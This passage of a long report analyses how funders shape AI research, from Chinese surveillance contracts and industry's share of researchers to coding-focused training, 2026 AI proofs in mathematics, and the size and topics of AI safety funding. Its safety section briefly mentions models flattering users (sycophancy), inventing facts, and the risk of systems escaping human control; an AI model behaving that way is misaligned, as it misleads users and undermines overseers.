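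The data study supports part of the theory. A government can make one kind of AI cheaper to develop, and companies then produce more of it for everyone. In an earlier draft with the same title, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) included this mechanism in a model of directed technical change. They concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI might promote growth by accident, but could also distort innovation and take resources from other work.

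### Unrest, procurement and new products

The second Chinese study, *AI-tocracy*, begins with why police buy the software. Beraja and colleagues combined the contracts described earlier with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher, public security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition AI in the next quarter.

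A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the researchers also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest takes place, but should have little direct effect on a police force's software budget. The researchers predicted unrest in each prefecture from local weather and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose even more after unrest predicted this way, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate could still be wrong if storms affected police budgets in some other way, such as by damaging equipment, but the result held after the researchers allowed for local income and government revenue.

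Some companies received their first public security contract after a quarter of high unrest. Within two years, these companies had released about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, a rise of 48.6 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers.

Winning any government contract in a tense city might help a company, perhaps through political connections. The researchers therefore compared these companies with others that won contracts from public banks, hospitals or schools in places with similar unrest. The estimated gap depends on the method:

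| How the researchers measured unrest | Adjusted for company size and contract value? | Extra products, all kinds | Extra commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported events | No | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Reported events | Yes | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |
| Predicted from weather | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Predicted from weather | Yes | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Every estimate is positive, but adjusting for size and value cuts the estimated number of extra commercial products by at least half. The researchers argue that this adjustment removes too much, because larger contracts are one way police demand helps a company. That is reasonable when asking whether police money encourages innovation, but the lower estimates are a better guide to whether police work has some special benefit beyond the money.

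Both studies are good evidence that funding can speed up one kind of AI, but neither shows whether surveillance contracts drew effort away from other kinds. Facial recognition companies without contracts did not produce less, and some seem to have produced more. But all the companies in the data make facial recognition software. If an engineer left a medical imaging company to work on police cameras, the data would include the engineer's new work but not the loss to medicine. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot measure such losses.

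### People and computing power

Data is only one of the things that researchers need. MIT Sloan summarises a 2023 article in the journal *Science* in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry was taking over basic AI research that universities had traditionally led. Thompson said academics were being priced out. The article tracks several kinds of evidence:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
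|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results with industry involvement | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare models. The last row covers 20 benchmarks, in areas such as image recognition and translation. In image recognition, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021.

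More recent figures show a similar pattern. Companies were involved in 92 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025. This list is broader than the ten largest models, so the figure does not continue the series in the table, but industry's share is already too high to grow much further.

Public and industry spending are harder to compare. Ahmed and his co-authors contrast $1.5 billion of AI funding from American civilian agencies in 2021 with more than $340 billion that industry spent worldwide. The industry figure probably includes company takeovers, because Quid recorded only $145.4 billion of private investment that year. If it does, the nearest equivalent for 2025 is Stanford HAI's figure of $581.7 billion for corporate investment. American civilian agencies budgeted about $3.3 billion for AI research in 2025, so public spending grew faster than industry's on this measure.

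Money spent on company takeovers doesn't pay for training models, so few academics would have noticed it. In 2026 the four largest cloud companies plan $720 to $740 billion of capital expenditure, while the president requested $2.2 billion for civilian AI research. Large training runs also need engineers who can keep thousands of processors working together, and few university groups employ them.

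Ahmed and his co-authors argue that AI lacks the division of labour found in many sciences, where universities do the basic research and companies turn it into products. In AI, the same models serve both purposes. Google researchers developed the transformer in 2017, for example, and companies put it into products almost immediately. Industry's larger share of people and computers can therefore affect the direction of basic research, because a company that decides which large models to build also decides which ones scientists can study.

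The article also credits industry with tools that academics use every day, including the free programming libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Universities may be able to do more AI research than before, even if their share of it is smaller. The larger risk may be that a few companies control the direction of research. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that concentrating the leading models in a few hands could reduce competition in research as well as in products. But *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which compares companies' publications, citations and training runs, describes a diverse group of companies, even though Google, OpenAI and Meta lead on the main measures.

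Hiring figures also have a selection problem. A student who already wants to train very large language models has good reason to join a company, while one who prefers logic or small datasets may stay at a university. Their research would differ even if their employers had no influence on them. A better test would follow researchers before and after they changed jobs and compare them with similar researchers who stayed.

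### What researchers study

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos used software to identify the topics of AI papers posted online, then measured how diverse those topics were.

One simple measure of diversity is the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics. If a field's papers are split evenly among four topics, the chance is 75 per cent. If one topic has 70 per cent of the papers and the other three have 10 per cent each, it is 48 per cent. Klinger and his co-authors also accounted for how much the topics differed, since two ways of training a neural network add less variety than a neural network and a logic-based system.

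"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in the years before 2020, which is a weaker result than a narrowing. It also found that papers involving companies were less diverse than academic ones. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, on AI's effects on society and on applications in areas such as health.

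Industry's growing share of papers would not narrow the range of AI research much by itself. Suppose university papers are spread evenly over four topics, while 70 per cent of company papers are on one topic and 10 per cent are on each of the others. If companies' share of papers rises from 22 to 38 per cent, as it did at the leading conferences, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are on different topics falls only from about 74 to 71 per cent. The range would narrow a lot only if academics also shifted towards the topics that companies favour.

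There is some evidence that companies influence what other researchers work on. According to *Who is leading in AI?*, which cites a later version of Klinger's study, papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other papers. But researchers might cite company papers because the methods work, in which case they would have followed the same path whoever had funded the research.

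Later work supports parts of the argument. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The share with an author from a company rose from about a quarter in 2008 and 2009 to more than half in 2018 and 2019. Only 15 of the 100 papers explained how the project met a need in society, and most justified the work by its performance or novelty. The sample is small and contains only successful papers. Academics also wrote many of the papers, so companies can't be the only cause of the focus on performance and novelty.

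The strongest objection to the narrowing argument is that agreement on a method can be a sign of progress. By the early 2020s, researchers who had used different techniques for images, speech and text were using transformers for all three. A count of methods would show less diversity, even though transformers had also gained new uses, such as helping biologists predict protein shapes. The danger is that an alternative with less funding never gets a fair test, and topic counts cannot show how good an untested method would have been.

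Topic counts also miss unpublished work. Companies choose what to publish, and the leading laboratories now keep much of their work secret. A company might study a wide range of methods and publish only a few. Topic counts, like the link between computer-vision papers and surveillance patents, show what researchers worked on but not whether a funder caused them to work on it.

### Why laboratories work on coding

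Companies also decide which tasks to train a model on and which benchmark results to advertise. Programming is a well-documented example. In February 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a preview of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. It said in the announcement that it had put somewhat less effort into competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more into tasks closer to how businesses use language models.

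Businesses soon paid a great deal for the result. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025, $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so they are larger than the money the company had received.

Most of this revenue came after the change in training, so it cannot have caused the change. But expected revenue could have, because companies that make coding tools were already paying for access to Anthropic's models. The announcement is unusually direct evidence that a developer considered its customers when deciding what to train. It is still Anthropic's public explanation of its own choices, and Anthropic has a reason to emphasise the needs of the businesses it sells to.

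Coding also has a technical advantage because a computer can test whether code works. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, gives a model a reported bug from a real software project and runs the project's tests to check the model's fix. Developers can use the same method in training to check thousands of attempts and reward the model for the successful ones, whereas a legal letter needs a lawyer to judge it. The laboratories' own engineers also write code, so a better coding model speeds up their work even if nobody else buys it.

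Comparing coding with other tasks can help to separate these explanations:

| Task | Easy to check automatically? | Large paying market? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Yes |
| Competition mathematics | Yes | No |
| Legal drafting | No | Yes |
| Poetry | No | No |

AI laboratories invest heavily in mathematics, where results rarely bring in money directly, which suggests that revenue is not the only influence on what they build. If it were the main one, they would work hard on programming and legal drafting, and would pay lawyers to mark the drafts. They may favour mathematics because its results, like those of programming, are easy to check. Prestige and the hope of improving a model's general reasoning may matter too.

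Anthropic's change of emphasis is evidence that revenue influences what developers build, because the company moved effort from one easily checked task towards others with more customers. Ease of checking does not explain that move well. But the company may also have thought that real software projects tested ability better than competition problems, regardless of revenue.

Better evidence would come from a change in demand unrelated to technical progress. The study of Chinese unrest used the weather in a similar way. If fraud bankrupted a large coding customer, for example, researchers could see whether its supplier moved training effort to other tasks. They could also compare laboratories that use similar methods but have different customers. Both tests would require figures for training compute by task, which laboratories rarely publish.

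## How capabilities paid for by one use reach others

When a company trains a model to fix software for paying customers, the model may also get better at mathematics, which brings in little money. If most abilities spread this way, it would hardly matter that advertisers can outbid farmers for researchers. Advertising money might even improve crop diagnosis more than a farming grant would, because it helps pay for a general model that no farming budget could cover. Electricity spread in this way. The first public power stations mostly sold lighting, and hospitals and laboratories later used the same supply.

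There is some direct evidence that AI abilities spread between tasks. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, compared similar language models trained with and without program code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent. Programming scores rose far more, about twelvefold, partly because the models trained without code could barely program at all.

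### The loop between a shared technology and its users

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard economic model of such spillovers in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). In their model, one industry improves a shared technology, such as microchips, and many others build products on it. The central assumption is that each side's progress makes the other's more valuable. A better chip increases the return on a hearing-aid maker's research, and better hearing aids increase the sales a chip maker can expect from its next improvement.

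An invented example with one general model and two groups of users shows how this works. The units are arbitrary.

- quality of the general model = 10 + 0.25 × users' total investment in their own tools
- advertisers' investment = 20 + quality
- scientists' investment = quality

The first line assumes that the developer improves the model more when users have built more on it, because it expects to sell more. At the start, quality is 30, advertisers invest 50 and scientists invest 30. Advertisers then invest another 20, perhaps because online shopping has grown. The developer responds by raising quality by 5, so both groups' own tools bring higher returns. Each group then invests another 5, which starts the next round.

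| Round | Rise in quality | Extra investment by advertisers | Extra investment by scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| All later rounds | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The scientists end up with a model that is a third better, although the advertisers started the loop by investing an extra 20. If the scientists had invested it instead, quality would still have risen by 10. But the group that starts the loop adds 30 to its own tools while the other group adds only 10, so the source of the money still affects what each group can do with the model.

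Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that everyone in such a loop tends to invest too little. The developer earns only part of what its improvements are worth, and users ignore how their spending benefits other users. A large early customer can therefore help everybody. American military and space programmes did this in the early 1960s by buying nearly all microchips.

The model uses a single number for quality, which is only a rough fit for AI. A developer can make an AI system much better at programming but only slightly better at legal drafting, and lawyers then gain less than the table shows.

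### What defence research does to private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, found across many industries that when government-funded research in an industry or company rose by 10 per cent, privately funded research there rose by 5 to 6 per cent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if microchips were an exception and military projects more often harmed civilian work by hiring scientists whom companies would otherwise have employed. An earlier version of the paper gave 4.3 per cent for defence research, according to ITIF (2019), an American think tank on technology policy.

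The later journal version, by Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), uses data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies to relate private research spending to government funding in earlier years. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may support industries that are about to grow anyway. The researchers therefore used predicted changes in each industry's defence research funding, based on its usual share of the national total. If aerospace usually gets 30 per cent of a country's defence research money and a security crisis raises the total by $1 billion, the predicted increase for aerospace is $300 million, whatever is happening in the industry itself.

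In an industry where the government pays for $1 billion of research and companies pay for $4 billion, another $100 million of public money would lead companies to spend another $200 to $240 million. Moretti and colleagues also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries, and that the extra private research raised productivity.

This is good evidence that defence research doesn't simply displace private research. But the extra research was in the same industry, where an aerospace company might have been developing another missile, so the result is little evidence of whether military AI helps medicine. Some companies may also have done the research to win the equipment orders that come with a defence build-up.

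The percentages also can't be applied directly to AI. A 10 per cent increase in the official American AI research budget for 2025 would be about $420 million. If private AI investment rose by 5 per cent in response, that would add $17 billion, or $41 for every public dollar, which is too much to expect. Public funding for AI is tiny compared with private investment, and the industries that receive a lot of defence research money are probably very different.

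### Tools that advertising companies gave away

Google released the programming library TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch soon afterwards. Both libraries calculate how to adjust a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The calculation is the same whether the error is a wrongly predicted click or a wrongly placed atom, so scientists could use the libraries almost unchanged.

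Companies that shared their software gave up little, because their advantage over rivals lay mainly in data, computers and customers. In return, outsiders fixed bugs, and new recruits already knew how to use the software.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous in 2020, on chips that Google had designed for its own services. AlphaFold 2 also relies on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, an architecture that Google's researchers had developed for translation. Google's advertising profits helped pay for the chips, the transformer and DeepMind.

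Scientists might have got similar tools anyway. A university group in Montreal had already released Theano, a library of the same kind. The group ended major development in 2017 as company-backed libraries took over. Advertising money probably bought faster progress and many more engineers to maintain the software, rather than the basic idea.

A company can also stop paying. In 2022 Meta's protein researchers published predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins, using a language model they had trained on protein sequences. Meta broke up the team the next year as it turned towards commercial AI. Biologists kept the published structures, but the researchers had to find other funders to continue.

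### From public chatbots to military accounts

The US military now uses general models that companies developed mainly for other customers. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Even the full $800 million would be less than a tenth of OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing in 2025 alone.

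The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform began with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in 2026, and 3 million military and civilian staff can use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Graham (2026) reported in September that it had more than 2 million users in one week, equal to about two-thirds of those staff (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Harper (2026) reported from a conference where Pentagon officials spoke that the platform had about half a million "power users" (*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The tools are popular, but these figures don't measure how much they improve the work.

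Adoption was probably this wide because an officer summarising a report needs much the same thing from a model as an office manager does. But ChatGPT didn't reach the platform until more than 13 months after OpenAI's award and nearly four years after the chatbot's public launch. The release followed months of security testing, and the approval covers only unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

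### The mathematical results of 2026

Investors and commercial customers supplied most of the money to develop the models that in 2026 solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematics departments could not have paid for that development themselves.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI |
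| 6 October | 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis; a result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which implies precise limits on how irregularly prime numbers are spread | Anthropic |
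| 23 November | Proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 24 November | Proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |

OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes solution on 28 August. By 21 September the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a count of 372 for October. One of those results, the Unique Games Conjecture, implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

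The last row is about multiplying two square tables of numbers, which AI models do constantly. With the method taught in school, doubling the width of the tables means eight times as much work. In October, OpenAI showed that a better method needs only about 4.8 times as much (2^(9/4)). In November, it proved that no method can beat that rate as the tables grow. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected a proof of this kind to be almost as hard as P versus NP. Methods like this often save time only on enormous tables, so the result may not make AI cheaper.

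Using the model took little computing compared with developing it. The average result in the October release took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results. This excludes the computing used to train the model and, presumably, failed attempts.

These results show that commercial money can reach pure research. They don't show how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from training for other tasks, because AI companies also train models on mathematics deliberately. Checking the results can be quick. OpenAI had a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*) and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, the next day. The Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) noted in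 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction by 20 November, while several without them had.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a statement is true, and the models helped less with that. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's later manuscripts as a form of raw research data. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them, and although the proofs are free, somebody has to pay for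 the mathematicians' time.

### Where transfer stops

Engineers may wait even longer. Kovac writes in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any practical use of the Navier–Stokes solution could be years away, if one ever comes. A technology needs other things before it becomes useful, which economists call "complements", and a better general model does not supply most of them.

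A lack of data is often the first obstacle. General models learn largely from public text and images, which don't include a hospital's private records or the raw signal from a new sensor. Project Maven reportedly became much worse at recognising tanks when there was snow. Ordinary photographs of tanks are easy to find, but overhead images of tanks in snow are much rarer, and somebody has to collect and label them.

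The next obstacle is fitting the model into existing work. A hospital has to connect it to patient records, test it and train the staff. An army has to do similar work on classified networks, with separate computers and staff with security clearance.

Some answers are also slow to check, however good the model is. A computer can verify a proof in Lean without a real-world test, but a promising drug needs years of trials, and a new way of teaching reading can't be judged until children have had time to learn with it. A general model can propose thousands of drugs or teaching methods, but that doesn't shorten the trials.

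The public in much of Africa needs warnings of sudden heavy rain, which better models alone have not provided. Many AI systems that forecast rain an hour or two ahead learn from radar images how showers grow and move. In the early 2020s the World Meteorological Organization's database listed 37 weather radars in Africa and 345 in Europe, although Africa is about three times as large. A neural network can't learn from storms that no instrument recorded, and forecasters can't easily check its predictions without measurements on the ground.

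Google has filled part of the gap with short-range forecasts based on satellite data, another transfer from a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. But many satellite instruments detect mostly the tops of clouds, so the system has to infer how much rain is falling below. More radars would help, but they need electricity, spare parts and technicians for decades, and few customers would pay for a flood warning that their neighbours get for free.

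### When the mix of funders matters

The mix of funders should matter least when a general model can do most of a task and its users can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming come closest to meeting both conditions. The mix should also matter little for office work because so many businesses already pay for it, and soldiers who write reports benefit from the same improvements as insurance clerks.

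Where investment goes should matter most when a use lacks an instrument, a dataset or a trial that no commercial customer needs. Making general models freely available could even widen the gap between well-funded and poorly funded uses. If an advertising platform, an army and a weather service all have the same model, the platform already has its click records and the army can pay for labelled footage, but the weather service may not have a working radar.

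Who funds a model also matters when the developer controls access to it. As of October 2026, OpenAI had published hundreds of proofs from an internal model but had not yet released the model, so the company still chose which problems the model worked on. A public agency may have good reason to pay for its own model if it needs control over it, as some armies and laboratories do. If it only needs the model's abilities, it will probably get more for its money from radars, soil samples or trials.

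## Who pays for safety research and what it studies

A general model's faults carry over from one use to another, as its abilities do. If it invents facts for an advertiser, it may also invent them for a soldier or a chemist. Research into such faults could help all these users, but estimates of its funding depend on what counts as AI safety research. The narrowest definitions cover only catastrophic risks from very advanced AI, such as systems escaping human control. Broader ones add bias, privacy and everyday errors.

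### Foundations

The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These sums cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organisations.

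Grantees may take years to spend a commitment, and not all of the money pays for research into making models safer. For example, Coefficient Giving staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which estimates laboratories' computing costs. Epoch's data help people judge how fast AI is advancing, but they don't fix faults in models.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Coefficient Giving and ten smaller funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million in donations for 2025 and a forecast of about $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses from public information. The $350 million forecast for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, is double the amount for the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice, because one funder may give through another.

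The bulletin's 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes more than $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalising. The grants cover engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, model safety and AI's effects on young people. If the foundation split the $250 million evenly among these four areas, model safety would get about $63 million. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion, shared between this programme and life sciences, without a timetable.

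Even with these errors, funding has grown a lot. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that AI safety received about $40 million in 2019 from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

Safety research may receive much more money if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects the resulting wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes, and nobody has pledged the money. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on their valuations, so a fall in share prices could cut funding for outside checks just when the companies were looking for savings themselves.

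### Governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American office that tests advanced models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan from another government fund. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year.

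Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. That would be almost $60 million if CAISI's funding is counted as the $10 million alone, or almost $90 million if the loan is included. The money pays for testing as well as research. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026), the British department in charge of it.

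The institute also leads The Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Some of this money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a £5.6 million pledge from OpenAI, so adding the project's total to a figure for company spending would count the pledge twice.

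### The laboratories' own spending

The leading laboratories do not publish comparable safety budgets, and this is the largest unknown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $12.4 billion on research computing in 2025. If they used 1 per cent of it for safety, that would be $124 million, while 10 per cent would be $1.24 billion, more than twice what all the foundations in the bulletin gave. Neither figure includes salaries or any work at Google DeepMind or Meta.

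A company's promise to fund safety research is weaker evidence of its spending than its accounts are. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

The companies' joint efforts are easier to measure but small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every seven hours.

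Even a company that wanted to publish its safety spending would have trouble calculating it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that responsible development needs safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million training a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something. The training means that the chatbot gives a hospital fewer invented drug doses, but it also helps the laboratory sell the product because customers trust it more. An accountant could reasonably count all of the $10 million as safety spending or none of it.

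Gifts of a company's own products cause a similar problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give operators of critical American services AI tools, training and technical help. This could count as safety, charity or marketing. If OpenAI values the tools at their normal price, providing them will probably cost it much less. Yet the US$1 billion is almost twice the bulletin's total for 2025, so including it would greatly raise any estimate of safety funding.

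### Safety funding as a share of AI investment

The table compares the bulletin's $550 million with four measures of AI spending in 2025.

| Compared with | Amount | Foundations' safety funding as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | $344.7 billion | 0.16% |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon and Alphabet | $219.4 billion | 0.25% |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $12.4 billion | 4.4% |
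| US government budget for AI research | $4.2 billion | 13% |

Safety research's share is 18 times as large when measured against spending on research computing instead of capital expenditure. This choice of denominator probably affects the share more than the laboratories' unknown safety budgets do. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent 10 per cent of their research computing on safety, adding that to the foundations' money would only roughly triple the safety total.

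Comparing safety research with other research is fairer than comparing it with capital expenditure, because data centres mostly serve users or train models. But 4.4 per cent overstates the foundations' share of all AI research, since the denominator omits salaries and every other laboratory. The comparison with capital expenditure is useful for judging whether safety research is keeping up with the systems that companies are building. The $1.8 billion forecast for 2026 would again be about 0.25 per cent of the $720 to $740 billion that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend that year.

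### Safety's share of research papers

By the latest count, safety's share of machine-learning papers is higher than most estimates of its share of funding. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences because the third, NeurIPS, had not yet taken place.

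This count uses a fairly narrow definition of safety, with work on fairness, truthfulness and reliability in a separate class. It also misses reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where much safety research first appears. An older Georgetown University estimate, covered in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research. That study covered a much wider range of journals and conferences, so the two results do not show that safety's share quadrupled.

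Definitions can change the number of papers even more than the share. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, 24 times the conference count, which covered a longer period.

### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at the harms that safety papers cover. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keyword searches and an AI model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

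The model then put each paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, or making a model act as people intend
- interpretability, or explaining how a model reaches its answers
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- the safety of AI agents
- policy and governance
- risks after release, such as addiction and manipulation

Strauss and colleagues found that company papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a model's release. Companies published little on risks that arise after release, and university researchers did most of the research on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities in the study, so their choice of topics may influence other researchers.

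The study's best-known figure is that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers covered high-risk topics such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all generative AI papers, and many of the papers on high-risk topics are not safety research. According to the study's breakdown, about 114 are, or roughly a sixth of all the safety papers. The gap in safety research on these topics is therefore less extreme than "4 per cent" suggests.

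In one of the tables, the row for "all generative AI" leaves out the safety papers, so dividing the safety row by it gives shares that are too high. With the safety papers included, and credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions, safety makes up 17 per cent of companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of universities'.

The next table uses the same adjusted counts to compare topics. The percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

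| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
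| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies published far fewer papers than universities on medicine and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues write that universities published three to five times as many, but by their own counts it was six to seven times as many. (Their text also lists 57 university papers on medicine, while their table lists 53.) Some of the universities have medical schools, which may explain part of the gap in medicine. Companies published twice as large a share as universities on false answers and coding errors. Both groups published very little on persuasion and addiction.

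Some of the apparent concentration on work before release comes from how the papers were labelled. Strauss and colleagues put several papers on sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users, under alignment, although the harm occurs in use. When they used AI models to check the testing papers, the models classified 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantially with systems after release. The search keywords were also narrow. The medical search looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients.

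A more serious limitation of the study is that companies monitor their products without publishing what they find. The study is good evidence that the public learns little from companies about harms from the use of their products, but much weaker evidence that companies don't study those harms.

### Which uses the research covers

Both counts mostly cover research on general models. Strauss and colleagues selected papers containing terms such as "language model" and "GPT", which would exclude most work on recognising faces or ranking posts. After adjustment, only 21 of their papers mention advertising, marketing or hiring, and they classed about six of those as safety research.

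The conference count covers every kind of machine learning, but it sorts safety papers mostly by method. Of the 2,328 safety papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and 298 about resisting inputs designed to fool a model. None of the 17 categories is for advertising, surveillance or military systems. The category closest to a scientific use is the risk of biological weapons, which has three papers.

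Such work exists under other names. Social scientists study how feeds affect teenagers and elections, computer scientists compare the error rates of face recognition across ethnic groups, and lawyers write about autonomous weapons. The conference count would miss most of this, or class it as fairness. Three conference papers are also a poor guide to research on biological risks, because Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity in 2026 by the time it published its figures.

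Research on general models can also help with specialised uses. A method for detecting invented facts could improve an intelligence summary as well as a school essay. But it would not show whether a social media feed keeps a teenager awake, or how often a targeting system mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.

### Why general models get most of the attention

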